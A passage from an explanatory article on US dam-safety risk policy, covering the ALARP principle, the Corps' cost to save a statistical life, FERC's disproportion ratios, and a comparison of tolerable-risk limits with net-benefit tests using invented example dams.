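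Reclamation also argues that further risk reduction brings diminishing returns, since a probability of 1 in a million is already a hundredth of its basic threshold and about 9,000 times lower than an average American's yearly chance of dying. These comparisons show that the danger to any one resident is small, but they don't account for the number of residents. Halving the risk at the dam that could kill 20,000 people would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the total annualized life loss of a dam on the diagonal.

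Such a repair might still be a poor investment. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, preventing 0.01 deaths a year is worth $100,000 a year, and making an already reliable dam twice as reliable could cost far more. However, Reclamation does not require this kind of economic reasoning for dams above the diagonal, where a repair may also cost more than the lives it saves are worth.

The most practical argument for the floor is that it saves money for more urgent repairs. Reclamation has many dams with failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and their problems are often easier to fix. Without the floor, dams that are much less likely to fail would compete with them for funding. This is a sensible reason to repair the more failure-prone dams first, but it doesn't show that the risk from the larger dam will be low enough once those repairs are finished. Reclamation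 could also handle the competition through its priority ratings, which it assigns after deciding whether a dam needs action.

France and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the agencies review where their societal risk guidelines stop falling, and adjust them if necessary. The Bureau of Reclamation's floor simplifies its chart, but above 1,000 deaths any additional protection depends on the growing expectation that the agency will act where practicable. Reclamation concedes that this is subjective, since different teams may disagree about what is practicable.

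## When is a risk as low as reasonably practicable?

In British law, a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) when every remaining way of reducing it would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. American dam agencies borrowed the term and use it mainly to decide how much safer to make a dam that already meets their limits. Each agency defines it somewhat differently, and the Corps' definition omits "grossly".

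### Origin in English law

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a widow sued the state-owned company that ran Britain's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage miners used to get around underground. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal advice charity, an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

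Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible", so the owner did not have to do everything that engineers could do. The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and prove that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

The phrase later became central to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which the British safety regulator HSE enforces. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, explains that inspectors presume an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the employer shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than simply balancing costs against benefits. It would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to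 prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE also accepts that bringing old equipment up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although partial upgrades may still be necessary.

The word "gross" is open to dispute even in Britain. The trade magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it came before the 1974 act. The UK Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* concerned knitting workers' hearing loss (Woods, 2011, *Case Comment*). SHP reported that Lord Mance, in the lead judgment, said the gross disproportion test places an "unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". But that case arose under an older factories law, and HSE still tells its staff to apply the test.

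### Legal standing in the United States

American law is less clear. FERC describes ALARP as one of two common-law principles that bear on risk, and says courts may use it to judge whether an owner has met its duty to protect the public. The other principle is strict liability, which most states have adopted. It grew out of *Fletcher v. Rylands*, an English case of the 1860s in which a reservoir failed and flooded a neighboring mine. Under strict liability, someone who collects water on their land must generally pay for the damage if it escapes. A dam owner might therefore have to pay even after proving that a further repair would have been far too expensive.

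The Bureau of Reclamation is more doubtful about ALARP's legal role. People who sue the federal government over a dam failure must do so under tort law, and Reclamation says it is unclear how ALARP fits into that law. As a result, no single definition is generally accepted. FERC suggests that dam owners consult lawyers when deciding how much disproportion to accept, and warns that its agreement that a risk is tolerable does not protect them legally.

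ALARP at American dams is therefore mostly agency policy, which weakens the burden of proof that made the British test demanding. A British mine owner had to convince a court that he had done enough, and the owner of a private hydroelectric dam has to convince FERC, but the Corps and Reclamation largely decide for themselves whether they have done enough at their own dams.

### The Corps' four considerations

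The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers adapted its version of ALARP from the New South Wales dam regulator. Its staff must consider:

- how far the risk is below the limit, since the case for more work weakens as the risk falls
- how cost-effective the possible measures are
- whether the dam complies with the Corps' essential engineering guidelines
- what concerns the community and other interested people raise in public meetings and comments

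The Corps gives no weights for these considerations and calls the conclusion "ultimately a matter of judgment".

Regulators can judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable without any calculation, by checking for compliance with good practice. HSE decides the great majority of cases this way, comparing an employer's precautions with those it would normally expect. FERC will normally treat a dam that fully complies with its engineering guidelines as safe enough in the long term. This saves effort, but it again makes decisions depend largely on design standards, which FERC itself says deal poorly with internal erosion and human error. A dam could meet every standard even though a cheap repair would make it safer. FERC partly addresses this by suggesting that owners of compliant dams look for simple, low-cost improvements.

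### The cost to save a statistical life

The Corps measures cost-effectiveness by the cost to save a statistical life, which is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent:

$$\text{Cost to save a statistical life}=\frac{C-(D_0-D_1)-(M_0-M_1)}{A_0-A_1}$$

C is the measure's annual cost, D is the expected annual economic loss from dam failure, M is the annual cost of operation and maintenance, and A is the annualized life loss. The subscript 0 means without the measure and 1 means with it.

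The economic loss includes damaged property, the lost value of the dam's water and power, and the cost of the emergency response, but not wider effects on the regional economy. If the savings exceed the measure's cost, the numerator is negative and the Corps counts the cost per life as zero, because the measure would be worth doing even if it saved no lives.

In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE similarly defines the cost of a measure as the net sacrifice after deducting the owner's own gains, such as lower costs for replacing equipment.

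Suppose a dam has an annualized life loss just under the limit of 0.001. Engineers could add a filter for $2 million, which would lower the figure to 0.0002 and avoid an average of $20,000 a year in economic losses. Spread over 50 years at 3% interest, the filter would cost about $78,000 a year. If maintenance costs stayed the same, the cost to save a statistical life would be:

$$\frac{\$77{,}700-\$20{,}000}{0.001-0.0002}\approx\$72\text{ million}$$

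The Corps compares this figure with the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts that value at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from $9.2 million for 2013, because prices and real incomes have risen. Dividing $72 million by $14.2 million gives a disproportion ratio of about 5.

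The Corps considers the case for a measure stronger when its cost per life saved is below the value of a statistical life, and weaker when it is equal or higher. A ratio of 5 therefore counts against the filter, but the other three considerations could still lead the Corps to build it.

### How much disproportion is too much?

HSE allows a higher ratio for a larger risk. In 2003 ANCOLD, the Australian dam association, turned this idea into a scale of costs per life saved. FERC converted the scale into disproportion ratios, using a value of about $10 million per statistical life:

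| Case for the measure | Ratio if the risk is just below the tolerable-risk limit | Ratio if the risk is just above the broadly acceptable region |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Less than 0.5 | Less than 0.2 |
| Strong | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Poor | 10 or more | 3 or more |

A "poor" rating means the owner has a good argument for leaving the measure out. The small gaps between "very strong" and "strong" appear in FERC's version and probably result from rounding.

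The case for the filter is moderate because the dam's risk is just below the limit. The same ratio would be rated poor for a dam near the broadly acceptable region, where the risk is about 100 times lower. FERC provides no ratings for risks in between, and half of its scale depends on the broadly acceptable region, which it doesn't recognize for dams.

Even a ratio of 10 limits spending fairly tightly. Removing all the risk from a dam just under the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year would save lives worth about $14,200 a year. Ten times that, $142,000 a year for 50 years at 3%, would pay for about $3.7 million of construction. Any work that cost more than this, after deducting the economic losses it avoided, would rate as poor even if it removed all the risk. But if the same dam were just above the limit, the Corps' 2014 regulation would normally require the agency to reduce the risk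 to the limit at any cost. A slight change in the risk estimate could therefore greatly change how much the agency has to spend.

### How firm is the result?

The filter's moderate rating depends on several uncertain numbers. At 7% interest instead of 3%, the filter would cost about $145,000 a year, the cost per life would rise to $156 million, and the ratio would be 11, which rates as poor.

An error in the risk estimate could matter more. If the true risk to life were half the estimate, both before and after the work, the filter would prevent only 0.0004 deaths a year, and the ratio would be just over 10, which is again poor. If the true risk were twice the estimate, the dam's annualized life loss would be almost 0.002, which is above the limit, and the Corps would have to reduce the risk whatever the ratio. Reclamation regards an error by a factor of two or three as having little practical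 importance, but here an error by a factor of two in either direction could change the decision about the filter.

The ratio also depends on how engineers divide up the work. Suppose the filter has two sections:

| | Cost | Economic loss avoided per year | Reduction in annualized life loss | Cost to save a statistical life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section across the old river channel | $800,000 | $15,000 | 0.0006 | $27 million | 1.9 |
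| Section along the rest of the dam | $1,200,000 | $5,000 | 0.0002 | $208 million | 14.7 |
| Whole filter | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | 0.0008 | $72 million | 5.1 |

The case is strong for the filter's river section and poor for the other, but a team that considered only the whole filter would judge the case moderate. The Corps partly guards against this by telling its staff to develop repairs in separate stages where practicable. It uses the results to help decide which projects to fund first.

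### FERC's version

FERC considers the same kinds of evidence as the Corps but makes the disproportion ratio a separate factor. It strongly recommends that owners calculate the ratio for every possible measure, but it lets them choose which ratio to require, as long as they document their reasons. FERC also sets no cost per life at which a risk automatically becomes ALARP. It says only that owners can more confidently defend stopping further risk reduction as the cost of saving another life rises.

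FERC does not set a ratio of cost to benefit above which a dam owner may forgo a repair. The owner, who would pay for the repair, proposes the ratio, and FERC reviews the argument for it. Two owners with similar dams could therefore choose different ratios and both have reasonable arguments.

FERC is firmer about affordability and does not consider whether an owner can afford to reduce a risk further when judging if it is ALARP, although it may allow a poorer owner more time. Otherwise, the safety of people downstream would depend on the dam owner's finances.

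Owners may also consider whether a repair would create new and poorly understood risks. For example, if construction might damage a dam's foundation, leaving the dam alone could be safer even if the repair were cheap.

### Reclamation's second look

Under the Bureau of Reclamation's 2022 guidelines, a team first decides whether the main risks justify action and writes the dam safety case. It may then apply ALARP by looking for other worthwhile measures, wherever the dam falls on the risk chart. The Corps and FERC use ALARP mainly to decide how far to reduce risk below their limits.

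Reclamation defines "practicable" very broadly. It starts with dictionary meanings such as "feasible" and adds "value added", "low-hanging fruit" and "having an intuitively high benefit to cost ratio". Reclamation has no formula for the cost per life and no fixed ratio. Because teams may disagree about what is practicable, they must discuss recommendations based on this judgment with the Dam Safety Office before making them formally.

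Reclamation generally excludes measures with grossly disproportionate costs. Its example is rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the annual failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. If a failure would kill 1,000 people, the work would save lives worth about $1,400 a year, or $37,000 over 50 years at 3% interest. A new spillway would cost far more, so almost any test would reject it. The example is little help in deciding whether to install the $2 million filter, whose cost is neither low nor absurdly high.

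The biggest difference from British law is that Reclamation's staff don't have to justify leaving a measure out. The agency describes ALARP as an "opportunity" to expand its actions, and says its teams "can" recommend practicable measures. An HSE inspector would presume that the owner should build the filter, whereas a Reclamation team could decide not to recommend it without proving gross disproportion.

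Reclamation is more willing to consider precautions whose benefits nobody can calculate. When the agency repairs a dam, it wants designers to consider extra defensive features even if they would not measurably reduce the estimated risk. Under the Corps' formula, such a feature would appear to save no lives, so its cost per life saved would be infinite unless its other benefits covered its cost. But a drain or filter might stop a failure that the risk team never thought of. Reclamation applies the same reasoning to temporary precautions taken before a permanent repair, to risks during construction, and to serious incidents short of dam failure.

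### Is ALARP just cost-benefit analysis weighted toward safety?

When an agency uses a disproportion ratio, the calculation is a cost-benefit test with extra weight on lives. Let ΔD be the economic loss avoided per year, ΔA the reduction in annualized life loss, V the value of a statistical life, and C the annual cost. If maintenance costs don't change, a measure passes when

$$\Delta D+k\times V\times\Delta A\ge C$$

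where k is the highest ratio the agency will accept. When k is 1, this is a net-benefit test. The filter's benefits would be $20,000 + $11,400 = $31,400 a year, well below its cost of about $78,000. When k is 10, the lives saved count for $113,600, the benefits rise to $133,600, and the filter passes. Only lives receive the extra weight, since a dollar of property damage still counts as a dollar.

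HSE uses cost-benefit analysis weighted in this way to inform difficult decisions, such as those about high hazards or new technology, but treats the result as only one consideration.

Varying the weight with the risk can mean saving fewer lives for the same money. Suppose a measure at a dam just below the limit costs $100 million per life saved, and a measure at a much safer dam costs $50 million. The ratios are about 7 and 3.5, so the Australian scale rates the expensive measure as moderate and the cheaper one as poor. An agency that followed these ratings would choose the expensive measure and save half as many lives per dollar as it would with the cheaper one.

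The usual defense would be equity, because people below the first dam face more danger. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the Corps' explanation of its own system, in which the limits provide equity and ALARP provides efficiency. The Corps defines efficiency as the level of risk where the marginal benefits of a reduction equal or exceed its marginal cost, which implies a ratio of 1. Its cost-effectiveness measure is consistent with this definition, changing from favorable to unfavorable at 1, but that part of the ALARP test therefore gives safety no extra weight. Any extra weight has to come from engineering guidelines, community concerns or staff judgment.

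The description of ALARP as a weighted cost-benefit test therefore fits the Australian scale well, but the American agencies less closely. Reclamation's phrase "intuitively high benefit to cost ratio" could lead a team to reject measures that an economist would accept, since a net-benefit test requires only that benefits exceed costs. But Reclamation is also willing to add defenses with no measurable benefit, which is more protective than any test based on a ratio.

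Public concern can also outweigh the calculation. FERC says that where societal concerns are high, an owner would normally need to reduce the risk to at least 100 times below the limit. Its examples include more than 100 possible deaths, a nursing home or preschool just downstream, and a community that no longer trusts the owner after an earlier incident. If the dam in the filter example stood above a nursing home and FERC judged the concern to be high, its annualized life loss would normally have to fall to 0.00001. Even with the $2 million filter, it would still be 20 times too high, although the case for building the filter was only moderate on the Australian scale. FERC acknowledges that there is little guidance or precedent for taking such concerns into account.

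## When would a cost-benefit test decide differently?

A net-benefit test would reject some repairs that the Corps' limits require, mostly expensive work at dams that threaten few people. It would approve other repairs that the limits leave optional, when they are cheap and would protect valuable property. Dam safety is an exception among federal water projects, which ordinarily face a net-benefit test.

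### The ordinary test for water projects

The Corps has had to weigh benefits against costs in some form for more than 100 years, according to *Principles, Requirements, and Guidelines for Water Resources Investments*, an article from the law firm Mitchell Williams. The best-known wording of the rule is in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allowed the federal government to take part in flood-control works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue," exceeded the estimated costs. Such a rule compares only the totals, so a levee passes if it brings one town $3 million in benefits and costs taxpayers elsewhere $2 million.

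According to the Congressional Research Service's *Principles, Requirements, and Guidelines (PR&G) for Federal Investments in Water Resources* (2025), the 1983 planning guidelines required planners to choose the plan with the greatest net economic benefit consistent with protecting the environment, unless the head of the department granted an exception. Suppose a small levee would cost $10 million and bring benefits of $15 million, while a larger one would cost $20 million and bring $27 million. Both levees' benefits exceed their costs, and the small one has the better ratio, but planners would choose the larger one because its net benefit is $7 million instead of $5 million.

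Broader guidelines largely replaced these in 2015. In December 2024, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) issued its own procedures for applying them. The procedures took effect on January 18, 2025, and were still in force in June 2026 as part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corps of Engineers Agency Specific Procedures* (2024). The Corps must now "strive to maximize net public benefits," which include social and environmental gains as well as economic ones. Planners analyze the benefits and costs of each alternative, and where they can't put a dollar figure on an effect, they measure it in other units or describe it. Officials could therefore choose a plan whose monetary benefits fell short of its cost if they thought its other benefits made up the difference. When the government consulted the public on the broader guidelines, commenters often complained that the criteria for choosing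 a project were unclear.

### How dam safety departs from it

Dam safety studies follow most of the 1983 process. *Dam Safety Modification Studies* (Buchanan and Zaborowski 2019), a presentation for Corps planners, matches the two step by step, from identifying the problem to comparing alternative plans. But the Corps judges dam safety plans against its tolerable-risk guidelines, and under its 2014 regulation staff normally don't work out which plan has the greatest net economic benefit.

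The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers calculates a benefit-cost ratio for each possible repair, but only to show how economically efficient the repair is. No repair has to reach a particular ratio. The ratio counts only the economic losses that the repair would avoid, because the Corps considers lives separately, through the cost to save a statistical life. Net benefits can still affect when a dam is repaired, because they help determine its place in the queue for funding.

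An earlier Corps rule, from 1997, compared the cost of a repair with the benefits of the whole dam, which made the test easy to pass. If a dam supplied water and power worth $10 million a year after running costs, a repair costing $2 million a year would pass even if it prevented only $50,000 a year in expected losses. This makes sense if the government would otherwise have to close the dam, because the repair then preserves the full $10 million. But if the dam would keep running unrepaired, the repair gains only the $50,000, and the 1997 rule counts benefits that people would have had anyway.

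It is unclear how the 2025 procedures affect dam repairs. They cover modifications to existing facilities, and require a full analysis for projects above $30 million and none for those below $15 million. They exclude emergency work, routine maintenance and several other activities, but don't list dam safety studies as either covered or excluded. The two rules could conflict over a repair that costs far more than its monetary benefits. However, officials could treat public safety, one of the procedures' guiding principles, as a benefit that can't be fully measured in money.

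Circular A-4 often comes up in debates about cost-benefit tests. In it, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to analyze the benefits and costs of regulations. The circular does not apply directly to the dam guidelines, because they mostly govern what an agency spends on its own dams. A companion document on federal spending, Circular A-94, exempts water resource projects, as the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), a research center at New York University, pointed out in comments to the Corps. The Corps' 2025 procedures still refer planners to both circulars for methods of putting benefits into dollars. FERC's guidelines are closer to a regulation, because dam owners rather than FERC pay for the repairs, but FERC let owners choose whether to use them.

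### Three dams under both tests

Three invented dams show how the tests can disagree. The farm dam is in poor condition and threatens a farmhouse. The factory dam is in better condition and stands above an industrial district where few people live. The city dam is extremely reliable, but a large city lies below it. Suppose repairing each dam would remove nearly all its risk, the cost of the repair is spread over 50 years at 3% interest, and preventing a death is worth $13 million, slightly less than the US Department of Transportation's current figure.

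| | Farm dam | Factory dam | City dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per year | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Deaths if it fails | 2 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Damage if it fails | $20 million | $5 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of repair | $60 million | $2 million | $500 million |
| Annualized life loss | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Value of deaths avoided per year | $26,000 | $6,500 | $130,000 |
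| Damage avoided per year | $20,000 | $250,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost per year | $2.3 million | $78,000 | $19.4 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | 2 cents | $3.30 | 0.7 cents |
| Net-benefit test | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Corps' 2014 limits | Exceeds them | Within them | Special review |

The farm dam has ten times the failure probability and twice the annualized life loss that the Corps' limits allow. Under the 2014 regulation, the Corps would have to reduce the risk whatever the cost. But over 50 years the repair would prevent only a tenth of a death on average, so it would pass the net-benefit test only if it cost less than about $1.2 million. If it cost more, the Corps' later bulletins might allow an exception because the costs would exceed the benefits, and the two tests would then agree.

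The factory dam's failure probability and annualized life loss are each half the limit, so the limits don't require a repair. A repair would easily pass the net-benefit test, and about 97% of the benefit is avoided damage, for which the agencies set no limit. The Corps would probably still approve the work under ALARP, because the avoided damage alone exceeds the cost. However, the repair could wait a long time behind work on dams like the farm dam.

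Of the three, the city dam has the most expected deaths per year, at ten times the ordinary limit. Because its failure probability is below 1 in a million, the Corps would send it to special review, and it would fall below Reclamation's threshold. It clearly fails the net-benefit test. A failure would do $30 billion in damage, but is so unlikely that avoiding that damage is worth only $15,000 a year.

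The verdicts on the farm and city dams don't depend much on the exact chance of failure. The farm dam's repair would fail the net-benefit test even if the chance of failure were 1 in 100 per year, and the city dam's repair would pass only if failure were more than 130 times as likely as engineers had estimated. The factory dam's verdict is less secure, since its repair would fail the test if the true chance of failure were less than about 30% of the estimate.

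An analyst could also change the city dam's result by giving more weight to deaths in a disaster, which a net-benefit test allows. The repair would pass if each death counted for about $1.9 billion, roughly 150 times the usual value. The Dutch limit for chemical plants implies a much heavier weight than that for an accident of this size, but the surveys of public attitudes offer little support for either weight.

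The tests agree more often where failure is fairly likely and many people live downstream. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 500 people has expected deaths valued at $6.5 million a year, enough to justify a $167 million repair before counting any property damage. At a dam that just meets the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, those deaths would justify only about $330,000 of construction. Unless the avoided damage is large, the limit therefore requires far more spending than a net-benefit test would.

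### What economic studies of dams found

Early critics thought benefit-cost analysis was too generous to dams. Analysts compared a proposed dam's benefits with the cost of building it, but assumed that it would never fail. Baecher, de Neufville and Pate (1980), in *Dam Failure in Benefit/Cost Analysis*, called this "possibly irresponsible," because dams that people had thought were well built kept failing. They proposed counting the expected cost of failure among the dam's costs.

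In a longer paper, Baecher and the same colleagues suggested assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year until research produced better figures. Suppose a proposed dam has a net benefit of $200,000 a year, but a failure would do $5 billion in damage. At the suggested rate, the expected damage is $500,000 a year, and the dam is no longer worth building. The paper also includes a screening factor to help analysts decide when the extra calculation is worth doing.

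Baecher and colleagues meant 1 in 10,000 as a stand-in for an unknown failure rate, not as a target, though both dam agencies later chose it as their basic threshold. The stand-in can help a government decide whether to build a dam, but it can't help an owner decide which old dam to repair, because it assigns every dam the same chance of failure.

Paté-Cornell and Tagaras (1986), in *Risk costs for new dams*, recalculated the benefit-cost ratios of three projects with the risk of failure included. They concluded that including this risk is critical when a dam's failure would flood a large, densely populated area.

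By 1990, some economists worried about the opposite, that the government was making dams too safe. A national inspection program set up in 1977 had found many high-hazard dams that couldn't pass the probable maximum flood. Lave, Resendiz-Carrillo and McMichael (1990), in *Safety goals for high-hazard dams*, estimated that modifying them would cost at least $10 billion. The work might never end, because engineers periodically revise the size of the flood upward. The flood standard was also stricter than the standards for other causes of dam failure and those that protect other structures from wind, earthquakes and storm surges.

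Lave and colleagues would have treated property and lives separately. For most dams, an ordinary comparison of expected benefits and costs would determine how much to spend on preventing property damage, perhaps with an adjustment for extremely large losses. Warning and evacuation programs would protect lives. If a proposed dam could cause a catastrophe, the government would first examine carefully whether to build it at all.

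Lave and Balvanyos (1998) went further in *Risk Analysis and Management of Dam Safety*, arguing that if a dam could pass the probable maximum flood estimated when it was built, modifying it for a later, larger estimate "is almost never a good use of funds." They preferred to spend the money on reducing damage from small and medium floods and on warning people about large ones. They also pointed out that a dam can survive a great flood and still release enough water through its spillway to kill many people downstream.

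Warnings work well for floods that forecasters can predict, but poorly for earthquakes or for erosion that nobody notices until the dam is failing. Paté-Cornell and Tagaras cautioned that people can miss or misread the signs of trouble, so monitoring can't eliminate the danger to life. Evacuation also doesn't protect buildings.

The harshest criticism came from Wayne Graham, a Reclamation employee (not the Chief of Engineers quoted earlier). In a 2000 paper, he estimated that bringing all US dams up to the current flood standard would cost about $75 billion. Water Power Magazine's *Placing risks in perspective* reported that he put the benefit-cost ratio of this work below 0.01 and found that saving a life could cost more than $1 billion. He suggested rejecting any modification that cost more than $5 million per life saved.

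The historical record roughly supports his figures. Over the previous 25 years, US dam failures had killed about five people a year, three of them when water overtopped a dam. The $75 billion, spread over 50 years at 3%, is about $2.9 billion a year. Even if the work prevented all three overtopping deaths each year, it would cost nearly $1 billion per life saved, before deducting any avoided damage.

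However, 25 years is too short to measure the risk of rare disasters. In 1889, the South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania failed from overtopping and killed 2,209 people. Averaged over the 125 years before Graham wrote, that one failure adds almost 18 deaths a year. If the $75 billion prevented 18 deaths a year, preventing each death would cost about $165 million. That is a sixth of the earlier figure but more than 30 times Graham's cutoff, so his case against modifying every dam still holds.

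Graham's argument about construction deaths is weaker because it compares a one-time toll with an annual one. He estimated that about 105 workers would die carrying out $75 billion of modifications, while overtopping failures killed fewer than three people a year. But the modifications would protect people for decades. At three deaths a year, modifications that stopped every overtopping failure would, after 35 years, have prevented more deaths than their construction caused. Some of the workers would also have faced similar dangers on other building sites without this work.

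These critics were objecting to the probable maximum flood standard, and the risk guidelines have since resolved part of their objection. Suppose a dam would fail only in floods that occur less than once in 100,000 years, and the failure would kill 20 people. Under the old standard, the owner might have to build a larger spillway. Under the risk guidelines, the dam's annualized life loss from floods is at most 0.0002, a fifth of the limit, and the owner can consider the cost. The economists' objection still applies to dams like the farm dam, where failure is quite likely but the harm would be small.

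### The equity argument for limits

The usual reason for spending more than a net-benefit test allows is fairness. A 1985 report from the National Academies found that engineers usually defended the probable maximum flood standard on grounds of equity, not economic efficiency. They argued that a dam should not add any danger downstream that its owner could avoid. In a 1996 study, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers said people assumed the standard provided, in effect, "zero-risk."

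Tolerable-risk guidelines allow some risk, so they need a different argument. The Corps and FERC base theirs on the equity principle of the International Commission on Large Dams. The argument has three premises:

1. People downstream did not choose the risk from the dam.
2. Nobody should have to bear more than a set level of such a risk.
3. Cost cannot override this protection.

If all three are true, the owner must reduce the risk from every dam to the set level, however little the work achieves per dollar.

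The claim that people did not choose the risk is true of only some residents. Many moved in after the dam was built, and some settled on low ground because the dam protects it from ordinary floods. The Corps operates its dams so that they never make a flood worse than it would have been without them. A resident may therefore be safer overall with a dam whose risk exceeds the limits than with no dam. But few people know their dam's estimated chance of failure, and children don't choose where they live. FERC treats choice as a matter of degree. It expects society to tolerate a risk more readily if the people exposed accepted it, have some control over it, or benefit from the dam.

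The exact level of a risk limit is arbitrary, as critics object, but so is that of a speed limit, and people still accept speed limits. Slightly exceeding the limit matters more for a dam, though, because it could cost the Corps $60 million, while a driver risks a modest fine.

A more serious problem with this premise is that it supports only a limit on individual risk. If the two people killed by the farm dam's failure are a couple whose house would certainly be swept away, each faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, ten times the limit. If instead 200 people live below the dam and each has a 1% chance of dying if it fails, the expected number of deaths is still two, but each person's annual risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. Equity then does not require the repair. The Corps would still have to repair the dam, because it would exceed the limits on failure probability and annualized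 life loss.

The claim that cost cannot override protection is the hardest to defend. Spending $60 million on the farm dam would save a tenth of a life on average. If other safety measures could save a life for $13 million, the same money would save four or five people. Graham pointed out that motor vehicles killed more than 5,000 American pedestrians a year, and most of them had no more choice about the risk than people who live below dams.

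Congress doesn't let the Corps spend dam money on crosswalks, but the same problem arises when the Corps chooses among dams. For the price of the farm dam's repair, it could repair 30 dams like the factory dam. That would prevent 0.015 deaths a year instead of 0.002, and $7.5 million a year in expected damage instead of $20,000. A defender of limits could answer that the risk to people below the factory dams is already within the limits, and that the government should help those in the greatest danger first. This is a reasonable ground for giving the couple below the farm dam extra weight, but not unlimited weight, which is what "regardless of cost" means. The Corps' own exceptions suggest that it doesn't quite believe in giving them unlimited weight either.

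Even if all three premises are true, the owner must reduce the risk but need not repair the dam. Buying the farmhouse for $1 million would protect the couple completely at a sixtieth of the cost of the repair. The dam's failure probability would still exceed the 2014 limit, but the Corps gives lower priority to dams that threaten no lives and judges them mainly on economic losses and the chance of failure. Planners of ordinary water projects must consider buyouts, warning systems and other alternatives to construction.

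Relocation has its own fairness problem if the owners don't want to sell, and it also depends on political support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Corps Provisions in Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026), in August 2025 the Corps paused completion of final feasibility reports that involved such measures "at scale."

Removing the dam may also be cheaper than repairing it. The repair costs $2.3 million a year. If the farm dam's water and power, after running costs, are worth less than that, the public would be better off without the dam, unless removing it were very expensive. The Corps' 1997 comparison of a repair's cost with the whole dam's benefits would have shown this.

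### The efficiency argument for a net-benefit test

The case for a net-benefit test starts from the fact that money is limited. A person interviewed for a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history observed that people just below a dam "don't want the dam design based on a benefit/cost ratio," but added that the government can't spend everything on dam safety. The efficiency argument turns this into a rule:

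1. Money spent on one repair is not available for other uses.
2. The government should spend money where it does the most good in total, whoever receives the benefit.
3. Analysts can measure that good well enough in dollars.

It follows that the government should not make a repair whose cost exceeds its benefits, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

One objection to cancelling the farm dam's repair is that Congress could spend the $60 million on something worse. An economist would reply that even a tax cut returns the money to people, who can spend some of it on their own safety. The case for redirecting the money is strongest when the Corps has a fixed budget for dams, because postponing one repair then directly frees money for another. The Corps accepts this to some extent, since its 2014 regulation lets it fund a lower-risk dam ahead of a higher-risk one if doing so would reduce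 the total risk from its dams more effectively.

Adding up benefits regardless of who receives them raises the fairness problem again. If the government doesn't repair the farm dam, taxpayers save $2.3 million a year and the couple each keep a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of drowning. The net-benefit test shows that taxpayers could compensate the couple and still save money, but it doesn't require them to do so. At $13 million per statistical life, compensation for the risk would be $13,000 a year each. With another $20,000 a year for the expected damage, the total would be $46,000 a year, about 2% of the yearly cost of the repair.

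Without payment or consent, the couple bear the risk for everyone else's benefit. Much of this equity objection would disappear if the government actually made these payments and the couple freely accepted them. But economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks, and someone facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year might demand far more or refuse altogether.

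The other difficulty is measuring losses that have no market price. The Corps lists damage to habitats and historic sites, relatives' grief, and the effect of many deaths on a community. Some of these losses may show up later in mental health spending and suicides. Officials can consider them alongside a benefit-cost ratio, but a rule that rejected every repair with a ratio below 1 would leave them out.

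The probability of an extreme flood is also uncertain. An interviewee in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources* oral history recalled getting upset when people proposed to estimate the chance of the probable maximum flood, because "Nobody knows what the probability of that is." The 1985 report from the National Academies discussed using either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If a larger spillway would prevent $5 billion in damage in such a flood, the expected benefit is $500,000 a year at the higher probability and $5,000 a year at the lower one. With a 3% discount rate over 50 years, those benefits would justify spending about $13 million and $130,000, respectively.

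Limits depend on the same probability, so this uncertainty is not in itself a reason to prefer them. If the dam would fail only in that flood, its failure probability would be exactly at the Corps' limit under one assumption and a hundredth of the limit under the other. A net-benefit test does need more estimates, including the damage, the interest rate and the value of a life. But without them, an official can't tell that repairing the farm dam returns two cents per dollar spent and repairing the factory dam returns $3.30.

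## What have the guidelines changed in practice?

The guidelines have mainly changed which dams the agencies repair first and what they do until a dam is repaired, and have done less to get repairs finished sooner. The Corps' 2014 regulation requires it to bring a dam within the limits whatever the cost, but Congress decides how much the agency can spend each year, and at least one repair took 16 years.

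### Rating the dams

Both agencies sort their dams into five classes, with 1 the most urgent. The table condenses the Congressional Research Service's description of the Corps' "action classes" and the Bureau of Reclamation's 2022 description of its own "priority ratings":

| | Corps | Reclamation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high urgency: almost certain to fail within a few years in normal operation, or an extremely high combination of probability and consequences | Immediate: typically, direct evidence of a condition that could lead to failure, and extremely high risk |
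| 2 | High urgency: too likely to fail to assure public safety, or a very high combination of probability and consequences | Urgent: very high risk, but no direct evidence of a failure in progress |
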